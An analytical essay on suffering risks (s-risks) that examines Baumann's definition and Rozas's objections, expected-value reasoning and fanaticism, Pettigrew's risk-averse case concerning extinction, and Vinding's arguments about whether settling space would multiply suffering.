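The total amount of suffering depends on how many beings suffer, how badly and for how long. Baumann thinks more powerful technology raises the stakes mainly by increasing the number of beings. Medieval farmers could not have kept animals on anything like today's scale, however little they cared about them. In an introduction to s-risks published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, he says technological capacity combined with indifference is enough to cause enormous suffering, even if nobody is malicious. Space settlement could spread sentient beings across many planets, and artificial sentience could greatly increase their number even without settling space.

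Unlike farm animals, programs are easy to copy. A farmer who wants twice as many hens needs more feed and space, and has to wait for the chicks to grow. If a sentient program could be copied, forty rounds of doubling would turn one into about a trillion, roughly 15 times the number of land animals killed for meat in 2020. The copies would still need computers and electricity, but companies might pay for these if each copy did useful work. Rozas gives the example of scientific experiments, which might be cheapest and most reliable when carried out on vast numbers of artificial beings.

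Baumann fears that people would care too little about such beings, which could be completely at the mercy of whoever ran them. People might fail to recognise that they were sentient, as many philosophers once did with animals. They may care more about a program inside a cute robot, even if it feels nothing. He also worries that after too many false alarms about sentience, people may not believe a true one.

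To show that artificial sentience is possible, Baumann imagines replacing the neurons in a brain one at a time with computer chips that do the same job. It is hard to say when the brain would stop being sentient. If this argument works, a machine that copies the workings of a brain could feel, but the argument is much less informative about a machine built to do accounts. He accepts that showing artificial sentience is possible in principle is not enough, since we could also build underwater cities but may never do so. In the interview, he thought the language models of the time were probably not sentient, and he made no confident prediction about the future.

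Even sentient programs need not suffer, and DiGiovanni says nobody knows how hard it would be to design digital workers that feel little or no pain. If it were very easy, an s-risk from this cause would be unlikely, because even people who cared only slightly would probably do it. If it made the workers slower or more expensive, the comparison with factory farming would be much closer, so Baumann's argument is strongest on that assumption.

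He doesn't think technology is bad in itself. Contraceptives can reduce the number of future beings, and meat grown from cells could replace animal farming.

### Whether the threshold is in the right place

Rozas objects that Baumann's threshold is arbitrary. Hurting a finger tomorrow clearly isn't an s-risk and suffering throughout the galaxy clearly is, but it's hard to say where between them s-risks begin. He also complains that industrial animal farming doesn't count. Baumann agrees that it doesn't, because by his definition an s-risk has to be far worse than anything happening now.

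The first complaint is not very serious, because many useful words have vague boundaries and nothing important needs to depend on where we draw this one. Suppose that a future with 1,000 units of suffering counts as an s-risk and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, while one with 900 units falls just short and has a 10 per cent chance. The expected suffering is 10 units for the first and 90 for the second, so we should worry more about the second even though it doesn't count as an s-risk.

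Comparing future suffering with current suffering creates a more awkward problem. If suffering grew tenfold every century for four centuries, people in each century would see the next increase as too small to be an s-risk, but by the end there would be 10,000 times as much suffering as at the start. Baumann could avoid this by comparing future suffering with the amount at a fixed date, such as the year his book came out.

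Rozas would rather define s-risks as possible futures that may bring about "substantial amounts of suffering". This would include factory farming, which makes sense because Baumann often uses it as his model. But "substantial" is at least as vague as "astronomical", and ordinary wars and famines would qualify too. Baumann could then no longer say that few people work on s-risks, since governments and charities already spend a great deal to prevent wars and famines. In *Question about terminology for lesser X-risks and S-risks*, an Effective Altruism Forum user asks what to call risks of the same kind with lower stakes. A separate name for them would let Baumann keep his threshold without suggesting that factory farming is minor.

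In a footnote, Rozas offers another definition of s-risks as futures that are highly disvaluable in expectation. This would suit people who think things besides suffering are bad. It would also cover a future full of injustice in which nobody suffered, so "suffering risk" would be the wrong name.

### A nearly perfect civilisation

Rozas also objects to counting total suffering. He imagines that we spread through the universe and everyone has an amazing life, except for a few minutes of very mild discomfort. With enough people, this would be an s-risk by Baumann's definition.

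Suppose a wonderful civilisation has 10²⁸ people, each of whom feels discomfort at an intensity of 1 on a scale of 100 for five minutes. That makes 5 × 10²⁸ units of suffering. In a horrific civilisation, 10 billion people are tortured at an intensity of 100 for 80 years, or about 42 million minutes, which makes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ units. The wonderful civilisation therefore contains about a billion times as much suffering as the horrific one, although its members spend only about a hundred-thousandth of 1 per cent of their lives in discomfort. Adding more people would make its total even larger.

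One reply is that Rozas's people may not be suffering in Vinding's sense, since a slight itch during a delightful conversation doesn't make the moment bad overall. But Rozas can suppose that those five minutes are slightly worse than neutral, and the total will be just as large.

He suggests looking at average well-being instead. His civilisation would have a nearly perfect average, so it wouldn't be an s-risk. But the average can be nearly perfect even when a vast number of people suffer terribly, which makes it useless for Baumann's purposes. In Vinding's imagined future of 10³² people, 10²⁴ live in extreme suffering. If we score their lives at −100 and everyone else's at +100, the average is 99.999998.

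Averages can also make a world look better when victims are added to it. If 1,000 people have lives at −100 and we add a million people at −90, the average rises to about −90, although a thousand times as many people are now in agony.

Rozas also suggests counting net-negative lives, in which the bad outweighs the good. This gives sensible answers about his civilisation and Vinding's future. However, it ignores suffering in any life good enough to make up for it, so 10²⁸ people could each suffer an hour of agony without adding to the count. It also counts a slightly bad life the same as a tortured one, unless we add up how bad each life is.

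Net-negative lives are also hard to count because we must first decide how much happiness makes up for how much suffering. Someone who weighs the worst suffering 3,650 times as heavily as the greatest happiness will find many more such lives than a classical utilitarian will. Artificial minds make the counting even harder. A program that feels pain for one minute before its owner deletes it has had a net-negative life, but if it runs happily for another year, that minute no longer makes its life net-negative.

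Rozas admits that all of these options have unpalatable implications, but doubts that those of counting total suffering are the least bad. Other writers on s-risks add a condition about intensity. Daniel refers to "severe" suffering and DiGiovanni to "intense involuntary" suffering. Knutsson and Vinding note that some negative utilitarians aim especially to minimise extreme suffering. The table shows which futures would count as s-risks on each measure, assuming that an average below neutral counts as an s-risk.

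| Imagined future | Total suffering | Severe suffering only | Average well-being | Net-negative lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ wonderful lives, each with five minutes of mild discomfort | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10³² lives, of which 10²⁴ are full of extreme suffering | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10²⁸ otherwise wonderful lives, each with an hour of agony | Yes | Yes | Depends on the weight of agony | Depends on the weight of agony |
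| 10²⁸ lives that are always slightly worse than neutral | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Counting only severe suffering seems the best of these options for Baumann, since it deals with Rozas's example and still counts the 10²⁴ victims in Vinding's. One drawback is that the last row then contains no s-risk, even though nobody in its immense population ever has a good moment. Another is that it needs a line between severe and milder suffering, and the series of slightly milder pains makes any line hard to defend. Baumann could give milder suffering less weight instead of none, but then a large enough population with mild discomfort would count as an s-risk again.

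## The argument for putting the worst outcomes first

A definition of s-risks doesn't tell us whether to work on them before anything else. Baumann takes up that question in the middle part of his book, where he asks whether we should focus on the long-term future, on reducing suffering, and on worst-case outcomes. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (2020), he had already set out the case as three premises:

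1. Longtermism: improving the long-term future matters more than helping those who are alive now or will be soon.
2. Suffering focus: avoiding severe suffering, or other harm on a large scale, has priority over aims such as a flourishing future for humanity.
3. Worst-case focus: we can reduce expected future suffering most effectively by preventing particularly bad outcomes.

Longtermism and the suffering focus together imply that we should reduce future suffering. The worst-case focus adds that we should do so mainly by preventing catastrophes, rather than by removing milder suffering from a future that would be tolerable anyway. Baumann treats all three as matters of degree, so a reader who only partly accepts each still has reason to give s-risks some priority.

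### What survives without each premise

Baumann, like the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues for longtermism on the grounds that future beings count as much as present ones and will, in expectation, vastly outnumber them. He notes that one can reach the same conclusion while discounting the future slightly. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a life in 1,000 years would still count for about 37 per cent as much as a life today. At 1 per cent a year, it would count for about 0.005 per cent, and little beyond the next few centuries would matter.

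Someone who rejects longtermism can still put suffering first, but will probably work on factory farming or painful diseases rather than the far future. Some of Baumann's projects would still appeal to them, because a better political system or fewer cruel people in power would also help those alive now.

Someone who accepts longtermism but not the suffering focus might want to ensure human survival or make a utopia more likely, but could still end up working on s-risks if they are pessimistic about the facts. Baumann thinks a classical utilitarian should compare how much suffering extra resources could prevent with how much happiness they could create, which is different from asking whether the future will contain more suffering or more happiness. He also points out that accepting both longtermism and the population asymmetry could be enough to justify a focus on s-risks.

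The case for optimism is that technology makes it easier to get what we want without causing suffering, that few people actively want to do harm, and that life has improved by many measures. Baumann finds this weak evidence, since factory farming grew rapidly in recent decades. His reply depends on giving moral weight to animals, and someone who considers only humans has more reason to be hopeful. Baumann told a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum that his book started from concern for animals, insects and machines, and that he didn't dwell on arguing for it.

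Baumann explains the worst-case focus by describing three possible futures: one with no severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one in which an s-risk has come about. If the gap between today's level and the s-risk is much larger than the gap between today's level and none, preventing the s-risk should come first, even though the s-risk is less likely. Someone who rejects this would try to bring about the future without severe suffering. Baumann also mentions a middle course of improving moderately bad futures, or doing things that help in many different futures.

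### A one-in-a-thousand chance

Rozas reports that in the book Baumann puts the probability of s-risks at one in a thousand or more. Given how bad they would be, Baumann infers that preventing them is one of our most important priorities under any plausible version of expected value theory.

How much this figure supports the argument depends on the scale of the catastrophe. Baumann once suggested that an s-risk might involve at least a thousand times as much suffering as exists today. If today's level is 1 unit, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 units comes to 1 unit in expectation, the same as if suffering continued at its present level. If the catastrophe would be a million times worse than today, the same chance comes to 1,000 units. Halving that chance would then prevent 500 units in expectation, while a guarantee of eliminating today's level of suffering would prevent only 1. The argument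 therefore also depends on Baumann's claim that a future moral catastrophe would very likely exceed anything so far by many orders of magnitude.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* gives four reasons to think the probability of astronomical suffering isn't tiny. Two are the growth of technology and of populations, which Baumann also emphasises. The others are that cruelty and indifference have already caused large-scale suffering, and that many separate paths lead to astronomical suffering.

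If there were ten independent paths to an s-risk, each with a probability of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one happening would be almost exactly one in 1,000. But the paths may not be independent. Indifference to unfamiliar minds could lead people both to mistreat artificial beings and to take animal farming to other planets, and a more compassionate civilisation might do neither. If either all ten happened or none did, the combined chance would still be one in 10,000.

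The Center for Reducing Suffering accepts that nobody can calculate a precise probability. Its reasons make a figure like one in a trillion hard to justify, since that would require near certainty about technologies and societies that don't exist yet. But they don't establish one in 1,000 as the right figure. A sceptic could choose one in 100,000 without obvious error, which would make the estimate of expected suffering a hundred times smaller.

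### How much suffering lies in the worst futures

Even a large risk of catastrophe might account for only part of the suffering we should expect. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, an essay on his website, Baumann proposes measuring the contribution of extreme outcomes by ranking all possible futures by how much suffering they contain and calculating what share of the expected total comes from the worst 1 per cent. He suggests that extreme outcomes might count as dominant if that share is more than half, or if the worst 5 per cent of futures account for more than 80 per cent of the total, though he calls these thresholds arbitrary.

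Baumann also uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it would be 0 if every possible future contained the same amount of suffering, and close to 1 if nearly all the expected suffering lay in a tiny fraction of futures. For global income it is between 0.61 and 0.68. He suggests that a value of at least 0.75 would count as dominance by extreme outcomes.

The result depends on the shape of the distribution. Baumann thinks one plausible model treats the amount of future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how much conflict there is and what people value. This gives a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve, σ, gives the Gini coefficient, G = erf(σ/2), where erf is the error function. The worst 1 per cent of outcomes contain a share Φ(σ − 2.326)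 of the suffering, where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point.

| σ | Suffering at the edge of the worst 1%, compared with the middle future | Gini coefficient | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 times | 0.52 | 9% |
| 2 | About 100 times | 0.84 | 37% |
| 3 | About 1,000 times | 0.97 | 75% |

When σ is 2, the Gini coefficient indicates that extreme outcomes dominate, but the worst 1 per cent of futures hold about 37 per cent of the suffering. A Pareto distribution, which researchers often use for war casualties, has a Gini coefficient of 1/(2α − 1), where a smaller α means more extreme outcomes. When α is 1.1, the coefficient is 0.83, about the same as for the log-normal distribution with σ at 2, but the worst 1 per cent of futures hold about 66 per cent of the suffering. For Baumann's purpose the share seems more useful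 than the coefficient, because it directly shows how much suffering we would miss by ignoring everything except the worst futures.

Suppose that, in the log-normal model, the median future contains as much suffering as today and the chance of at least 1,000 times as much equals the one-in-a-thousand floor. Then σ is about 2.2, and s-risks account for about 20 per cent of expected suffering. If the chance is one in a hundred, σ is about 3 and s-risks account for about 74 per cent. The worst outcomes may therefore deserve a fifth of our attention or most of it, depending on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

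The assumption that the factors are independent also matters. If four independent factors each have a spread of 1, their product has a σ of 2. If the factors tend to rise and fall together, as conflict and hatred plausibly do, σ will be larger and the worst futures will account for a greater share.

Baumann has to decide what to count as a possible future. The amount of suffering could vary enormously depending on how large the universe is and whether we live in a simulation, neither of which we know, but variation of this kind is little help in deciding what to do. He therefore imagines that civilisation eventually settles into a stable state, and compares the possible states by their expected suffering, given what we know now. This averages over many of the big unknowns, which makes the distribution of suffering less extreme. Baumann accepts that the worst outcomes are more likely to dominate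 without this averaging.

He then considers how often extremes dominate in other areas. The evidence is fairly strong for wars, where a few conflicts cause a very large share of the deaths. It is less clear for crime, and police forces divide their resources between murders and lesser offences. Few people worry much about an earthquake that kills half the population.

Future suffering might be more extreme than any of these, since most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with what is physically possible. Baumann isn't sure that this makes the range unusually wide, because wars also vary by many orders of magnitude. He says threats could in principle produce extreme suffering, but thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry them out on a large scale. It is also unclear whether one source of suffering dominates today, since industrial fishing and insect farming may be comparable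 to factory farming, which people often call the dominant source.

He concludes that we should spend a significant fraction of our resources on the worst cases and the rest on other outcomes. This fits the evidence he gives, although nobody knows how large the fraction should be. He also warns that the worst futures might be bad because suffering in them is hard to prevent. If so, we should work on other futures even if the worst ones contain most of the suffering.

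### Whether we can steer the distant future

The argument assumes that people alive now can predictably change the distant future. Baumann gives several reasons to doubt this. We get no reliable feedback on whether our efforts are working. Later generations can undo what we do, and they may understand their problems much better than we can. He also suspects that an illusion of control leads us to overestimate our influence.

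Later decisions could undo most of what we change now. If a change lost half its effect each century, only about a millionth of the effect would be left after 2,000 years. Longtermists therefore often look for a lock-in, a point at which some value or institution becomes so entrenched that later generations can't remove it. Without one, a very long future gives us much less opportunity to make a difference than its length suggests.

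A large population may also dilute our influence. If 10 billion people share control of the future equally, each determines one ten-billionth of what happens to 10 billion people, which is equivalent to determining what happens to one person. If the population were a billion times larger, each person would have a billionth of the control over a billion times as many people, so their total influence would be the same. Baumann says that, at first sight, this dilution exactly cancels out the astronomical stakes.

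He replies that we aren't in the same position as everyone else. If the future is long, nearly everybody will live after us, and we can influence them while they can't influence us. He compares our generation to a population bottleneck. Rozas reports another reply from the book, that early efforts in a neglected field are very likely to be effective.

The cancellation also fails when the victims have no say. Farmed animals and sentient programs don't vote or fight wars, so adding more of them increases the suffering without diluting anyone's influence. If a trillion people controlled a future with 10²⁰ suffering programs, each person's share of control would still correspond to 100 million victims. This gives Baumann a good reason to focus on beings that can't defend themselves, but later generations could still reverse what we do for them.

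Baumann suggests two less ambitious aims. One is to leave civilisation in a better state in one or two centuries, in the hope that this leads to better long-term outcomes. The other is to save and invest money for people who will have better opportunities to use it. He calls saving particularly robust, but it only postpones the question of what to spend the money on, and the money's future owners may not share the donor's aims.

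A more serious worry is that we may not know whether an act will make the long-run future better or worse, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Vinding, in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, responds by asking how a morally virtuous person would relate to suffering. Such a person would not be cruel, indifferent or passive, and would rely on practical judgement instead of simple rules. This is a sensible way to live with uncertainty, but it gives less support to Baumann's third premise, since a virtuous person might just as well spend their life caring for the sick.

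Vinding says in the title of one of his *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* that radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply similar uncertainty about strategies. A chess player, for instance, can't predict the board thirty moves ahead but knows that losing the queen is usually bad. However, chess players know this from millions of finished games, and nobody has seen how a civilisation's long-term future turns out. Our evidence about which strategies are robust comes from much shorter stretches of history.

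Baumann credits Vinding with the point that, even if extreme outcomes contain most of the expected suffering, many of them may come about in ways we haven't thought of. We might then do better with measures that help in many scenarios than with measures aimed at one. Someone can therefore accept the worst-case focus and still distrust elaborate stories about how a particular catastrophe would unfold.

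### Fanaticism

Rozas thinks Baumann overlooks a deeper problem with expected value. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of preventing 10⁴⁰ units of suffering has the same expected value as preventing 10²⁰ units for certain. A catastrophe that would be bad enough will therefore take priority over everything else, however unlikely it is. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and Rozas says Baumann endorses it.

Baumann is cautious about expected value reasoning in his 2020 essay, writing that there is "a fine line between taking expected values seriously and falling victim to Pascalian reasoning". Pascal argued that we should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any worldly loss. One of Baumann's reasons for caution is the common aversion to fanatical conclusions. He concludes that further work on s-risks is valuable but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work,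 though he says that people who are highly confident in expected value reasoning should arguably accept its conclusions.

Baumann may have become bolder in the book Rozas is describing, which came out two years later. But Rozas's summary includes the floor of one in a thousand, which Baumann wouldn't need if he thought any probability above zero was enough. Rozas is right that anyone who accepts expected value theory without restriction is committed to fanaticism, but Baumann's case for s-risks doesn't depend on fanaticism if the floor is roughly right.

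One in a thousand isn't a small risk by ordinary standards. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that we routinely insure or take precautions against one-in-a-million risks. But the relevant probability for a donor is the chance that their own contribution makes the difference. If the risk is one in a thousand and a lifetime's work removes a millionth of it, that chance is one in a billion. Someone could still join a large collective effort for the same reason people vote, but the one-in-a-thousand figure alone isn't enough to justify the decision.

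Baumann also raises the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps branching and some very bad outcomes actually happen in some branches. This may make small probabilities seem more real and help people take the risk seriously, but it doesn't change the calculation. A branch with a tiny share of reality seems to deserve the same weight as an outcome with a tiny probability.

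The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. The Center for Reducing Suffering observes that any cut-off seems arbitrary. It can also give different answers depending on how finely we divide the possibilities. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an s-risk might consist of 10,000 scenarios, each with a probability of one in ten million. With a cut-off of one in a million, we would ignore each scenario on its own but take the whole group seriously.

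More refined ways of avoiding fanaticism have their own drawbacks. Suppose we could prevent 1 unit of suffering for certain. A 99 per cent chance of preventing 10 units seems better, and a 98.01 per cent chance of preventing 100 seems better still. If we keep accepting such trades, each reducing the chance of success by 1 per cent of its previous value, then after 2,000 of them we will prefer a chance of about one in 500 million of preventing 10²⁰⁰⁰ units to preventing 1 unit for certain. To avoid this, we would have to refuse one of the trades, even though it multiplies the benefit by ten and hardly reduces the chance of success.

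In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call theories that accept such gambles reckless and the alternative timid. They show that recklessness conflicts with very plausible principles and leads us to prefer any chance of an infinite gain, however tiny, to any guaranteed finite gain. Theories other than expected value theory face these problems too. So neither Baumann nor his critics have an easy solution, and Rozas admits that we lack a good alternative.

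Rozas recommends that readers who can't accept fanaticism work on s-risks that are more likely but less severe, which would require his broader definition of an s-risk.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) questions the use of expected value. He thinks we may, and perhaps must, give more weight to bad outcomes when we choose under uncertainty, even if happiness and suffering matter equally. If he is right, a classical utilitarian could be especially concerned about the worst futures without accepting Baumann's suffering focus.

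His example is a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she will certainly see 49 new species. At the other she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, which gives an expected 50. Choosing the first reserve still seems reasonable.

Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows this choice. We start with the worst possible outcome and add each improvement on it, multiplied by a function R of the probability of doing at least that well. With three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, an option is worth

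u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p¹·⁵, the chooser is moderately averse to risk. Sheila's gamble is then worth 100 × 0.5¹·⁵, or about 35 birds, so she should choose the 49.

Pettigrew then imagines a donor who can give to the Happy Future Fund, which reduces the risk of human extinction, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which works toward a painless end to humanity. Either donation would change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. He measures value in years of extraordinarily pleasant human life and assumes that the worst possible future is as bad as the best is good. The last column shows the weight each future gets when R(p) = p¹·⁵.

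| Future | Value | Probability | Weight under risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| A long mediocre or shorter happy future | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 7 million |

By expected value, the happy future counts 100 times as much as the miserable one because it is 100 times as likely. The Happy Future Fund is then easily the better choice, and a donation to it adds about a billion happy years in expectation. Risk aversion greatly reduces the weight of the happy future and slightly increases the weight of the miserable one, so that the miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. A long future then looks worse than none, so a risk-averse donor should choose the Quiet End Foundation.

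Even people who don't mind risk may have to accept putting the worst outcomes first. Pettigrew describes the leader of eight roped climbers who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch on which a fall would badly injure them all. Although five would want to go on and three would not, he thinks she should turn back. This suggests that when a choice could seriously harm others, the preferences of the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. Since most people are averse to risk, anyone choosing on humanity's behalf should be too.

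The conclusion depends only slightly on the probability of extinction and more on what makes a future good. If art, knowledge and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, the moderately risk-averse donor would choose the Happy Future Fund. With R(p) = p¹·⁶, even an eightfold increase would not be enough. Counting animals and artificial minds could strengthen the case for extinction, because they would add to both the happiness and the misery of a long future. Pettigrew says he doesn't know what to conclude, and he doesn't tell anyone to give money to end humanity. He hopes readers will think harder about risk.

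Rozas refers to Buchak's work when he recommends that readers who reject fanaticism focus on more probable s-risks. But her theory is little help against fanaticism about s-risks. As Pettigrew applies it, the theory discourages gambles on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, but it gives a tiny chance of an enormous disaster slightly more weight than expected value theory does.

Someone concerned about the worst outcomes also need not favour extinction. Pettigrew's donor can choose only between charities that make every long future more likely and charities that make every long future less likely. The Quiet End Foundation reduces the probabilities of the miserable future and the happy one by the same proportion, about one part in 100,000. Suppose a third charity could reduce the probability of the miserable future by the same amount without affecting the happy one. On Pettigrew's figures,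 the risk-averse donor should prefer it to the Quiet End Foundation, and someone who maximises expected value would also think it better than doing nothing. Running such a charity would require knowing what makes a miserable future more likely than a happy one.

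## Whether spreading into space would increase suffering

Vinding considers the spread of life from Earth into space one of the main things that could make a miserable future more likely. Space could hold so many beings that even people who disagree with him about its prospects agree that the value of the future depends mostly on what happens there. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) say in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that nearly all the expected good or bad in humanity's future comes from scenarios in which our descendants settle space. Vinding estimates that more than ten million times as much suffering could exist beyond Earth as could ever exist here in future. If technology keeps advancing at roughly its recent rate, he expects humanity to move into the rest of the solar system within a few centuries.

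### Two conditions

Vinding says an s-risk would come about if we settled space on a large scale without caring enough about suffering. Both conditions are plausible, since serious projects to settle Mars already exist and humanity's treatment of animals suggests that settlers might care too little. If there is a one-in-five chance of large-scale settlement and a one-in-four chance that the settlers would care too little, the combined chance is 5 per cent, fifty times Baumann's floor of one in a thousand.

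But Vinding's two conditions aren't quite enough. Suffering must also be useful to the settlers, or a by-product that they don't bother to prevent, as it often has been on Earth. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, points out that raising chickens, pigs and cows in a space colony would be impractical. Settlers who wanted meat would have a good reason to grow it from cells, even if they cared nothing for animals. Other kinds of suffering might spread more easily. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* gives the spread of wild animals as one way settlement could multiply suffering with humans still in control. Sentient programs would also need far less room than cattle.

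Vinding adds that many unrelated routes lead to disaster, and quotes David Althaus and Lukas Gloor on the "disjunction fallacy". People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen, and even judge it less likely than one of those events alone. This is a good reason to distrust a low estimate based on the implausibility of each scenario. However, on Vinding's account every route requires the same two conditions. If there is a 5 per cent chance that both hold, the total risk can't be more than 5 per cent, no matter how many routes there are.

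### A future that is almost entirely happy

Even if settlers cared a great deal about suffering, an enormous amount of it could remain. Vinding imagines a future of 10³² people in which one in 100 million lives in extreme suffering. In today's world, that proportion would be about 80 people, but out of 10³² it is 10²⁴, more than a hundred trillion times the number of people alive now. The imagined population fits an estimate he cites from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that the part of the universe we could reach would support at least 10³⁴ years of human life, enough for 10³² people to live a century each. Vinding calls the question of whether any good could justify this much extreme suffering the "astronomical atrocity problem".

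Gottlieb uses two ratios from Althaus to help show who should find the example troubling. The moral ratio is the weight someone gives suffering relative to happiness, and the factual ratio is the amount of happiness we should expect in the future for each unit of suffering. The future is worth having if the factual ratio is higher than the moral one. In Vinding's example, the factual ratio is about 100 million to one, if we count each life as one unit. Even someone who demanded a million happy lives for each miserable one would think that future well worth having.

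Readers will therefore reject this future only if they already think that 100 million happy lives can't make up for one life of extreme suffering. The example can't convince anyone else that happiness fails to outweigh suffering, but it does show people who are unsure how much their doubts matter, because they might have to oppose a civilisation far happier than our own.

Vinding thinks people with some more moderate views should also condemn it. Someone might hold that happiness can make up for a lot of extreme suffering, but not for more than 10²⁰ lifetimes of it. The imagined future contains 10,000 times that amount. They could therefore accept a great deal of suffering on Earth and still oppose settling the galaxy.

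Vinding notes that Tomasik considers the example's ratio wildly optimistic. If there were really ten happy lives for each miserable one, anyone who required twenty would have reason to oppose spreading into space, and the dispute would be much less about extreme moral views.

### War between settled worlds

War is one reason to expect a worse ratio. Vinding cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the author Phil Torres, who argue that catastrophe is the most likely result of settling space. Torres expects settlers to be either fighting their neighbours or living in constant fear of destruction.

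*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post, sets out the argument of Torres's article. The philosopher Hobbes thought that people without a common power over them would fight for resources, safety and reputation, so they needed a strong state to keep the peace. Torres argues that no such state could govern colonies around different stars. Isolated colonies would evolve into different species with different emotions and ways of understanding the world. They would also be too far apart to share institutions, and their weapons might be too powerful for deterrence to work.

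The point about distance is strong. Gottlieb cites an estimate by Kohler, based on the Roman, Mongol, British and Russian empires, that a government can't hold together if a message takes more than about three months to arrive or an army more than about six months. Mars is well within that range. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so even a radio message would take more than four years.

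According to Gottlieb, Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020) lists six dangers, including war, the divergence of species, totalitarian rule and the use of asteroids as weapons. Torres reached similar conclusions, but he says in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) that Deudney's forthcoming book inspired his own article, so we should probably count the two as one line of argument.

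Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies to Torres that war between stars would hardly ever be worth fighting. Attackers would have to cross an immense distance to reach defenders who were already at home and could destroy anything worth stealing. Even if settlers had claimed 99 per cent of the galaxy's stars, billions would be left undefended. He also dismisses Torres's suggestion of weapons that could destroy whole galaxies, because scattering the stars of the Milky Way would require converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns into energy and would take tens of millions of years. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* likewise argues that people would have little reason to care what their neighbours 200 light years away are doing, since colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about.

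These replies are convincing about attacks motivated by conquest or plunder, but less convincing about attacks motivated by fear. A colony that couldn't tell what its neighbour was building might strike first, and would need only a weapon that could wreck a planet. Ćirković expects our distant descendants to be more peaceful because natural selection will no longer shape them, but this is a guess, much like the ones he criticises.

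Peace between colonies might not reduce suffering much. Baumann's prosperous settlers could farm animals on thousands of planets without being at war with anyone. A war that wiped out their colonies would be terrible, but it might end more suffering than it caused. Colonies too far apart to invade each other would also be unable to stop each other's cruelty. If there were a million independent colonies, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of tormenting sentient programs on a huge scale, we should expect about ten to do it, and their neighbours might not find out for centuries.

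Torres similarly argues that, with so many beings in space, someone somewhere would run simulations full of agony. Ćirković objects that Torres leaves out the good that other simulations would contain. The strength of this objection depends on how much good the reader thinks it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering.

### Whether misery is cheaper to prevent than paradise is to build

Vinding thinks trying to avoid a dystopia does more good for the money than trying to create a utopia because, he claims, extreme suffering is easier to bring about than extreme happiness. Althaus and Gloor, whom he quotes, compare creating a vast happy civilisation without vast suffering to hitting a bull's-eye, and think steering away from broad classes of bad outcomes could be easier. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, they warn that settling space could multiply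 suffering even if nothing went badly wrong and things merely failed to go "right enough".

The reviewer who raised love and comradeship against Vinding objected that several steps are missing between the claim that misery is easier to cause and the claim that it is more cost-effective to prevent. The reviewer also doubted that many people were trying to build a utopia, since most charities try to relieve suffering, and asked why, if failure is so much easier than success, we aren't living in a nightmare now instead of enjoying modern medicine and more free time than ever.

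The reviewer later took back much of this, saying that effective altruist organisations, with the combined funds of a small country, might count as a significant group working towards utopia. The reviewer was also no longer sure whether the world was getting closer to utopia or dystopia.

The first objection still applies after these revisions. One match can burn down a forest, which is why forest fires are hard to prevent. If ten equally likely routes lead to an s-risk, closing one removes only about a tenth of the danger, so the many routes that make disaster more likely also make it harder to avert. Vinding compares success to solving a Rubik's Cube, which has vastly more unsolved arrangements than solved ones. But most futures that fall short of utopia may be mediocre rather than disastrous, in which case the rarity of utopia is little evidence of how common dystopia is.

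A donor's impact depends on how much their money changes the odds. Suppose dystopia has a 10 per cent chance and utopia a 0.1 per cent chance. Although dystopia is a hundred times as likely, cutting its chance by a thousandth would change the odds by one in 10,000, the same amount as raising utopia's chance by a tenth.

Vinding's better argument is that hardly anyone works on s-risks, so some easy opportunities probably remain, especially in research. He also recommends promoting concern for suffering, which would make his second condition less likely to hold and so reduce the danger along every route. Neither argument requires misery to be easier to create than happiness.

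### Suffering that is already out there

The same reviewer complained that Vinding had ignored the possibility that staying on Earth may mean leaving life elsewhere to suffer. Aliens might be simple creatures that tear each other apart for food, or intelligent ones with their own wars and genocides. They might also create s-risks and spread them from star to star. The reviewer concluded that we should settle space to rescue them or to get there first, and that even a catastrophe we caused among ourselves would be tiny compared with the suffering we might prevent.

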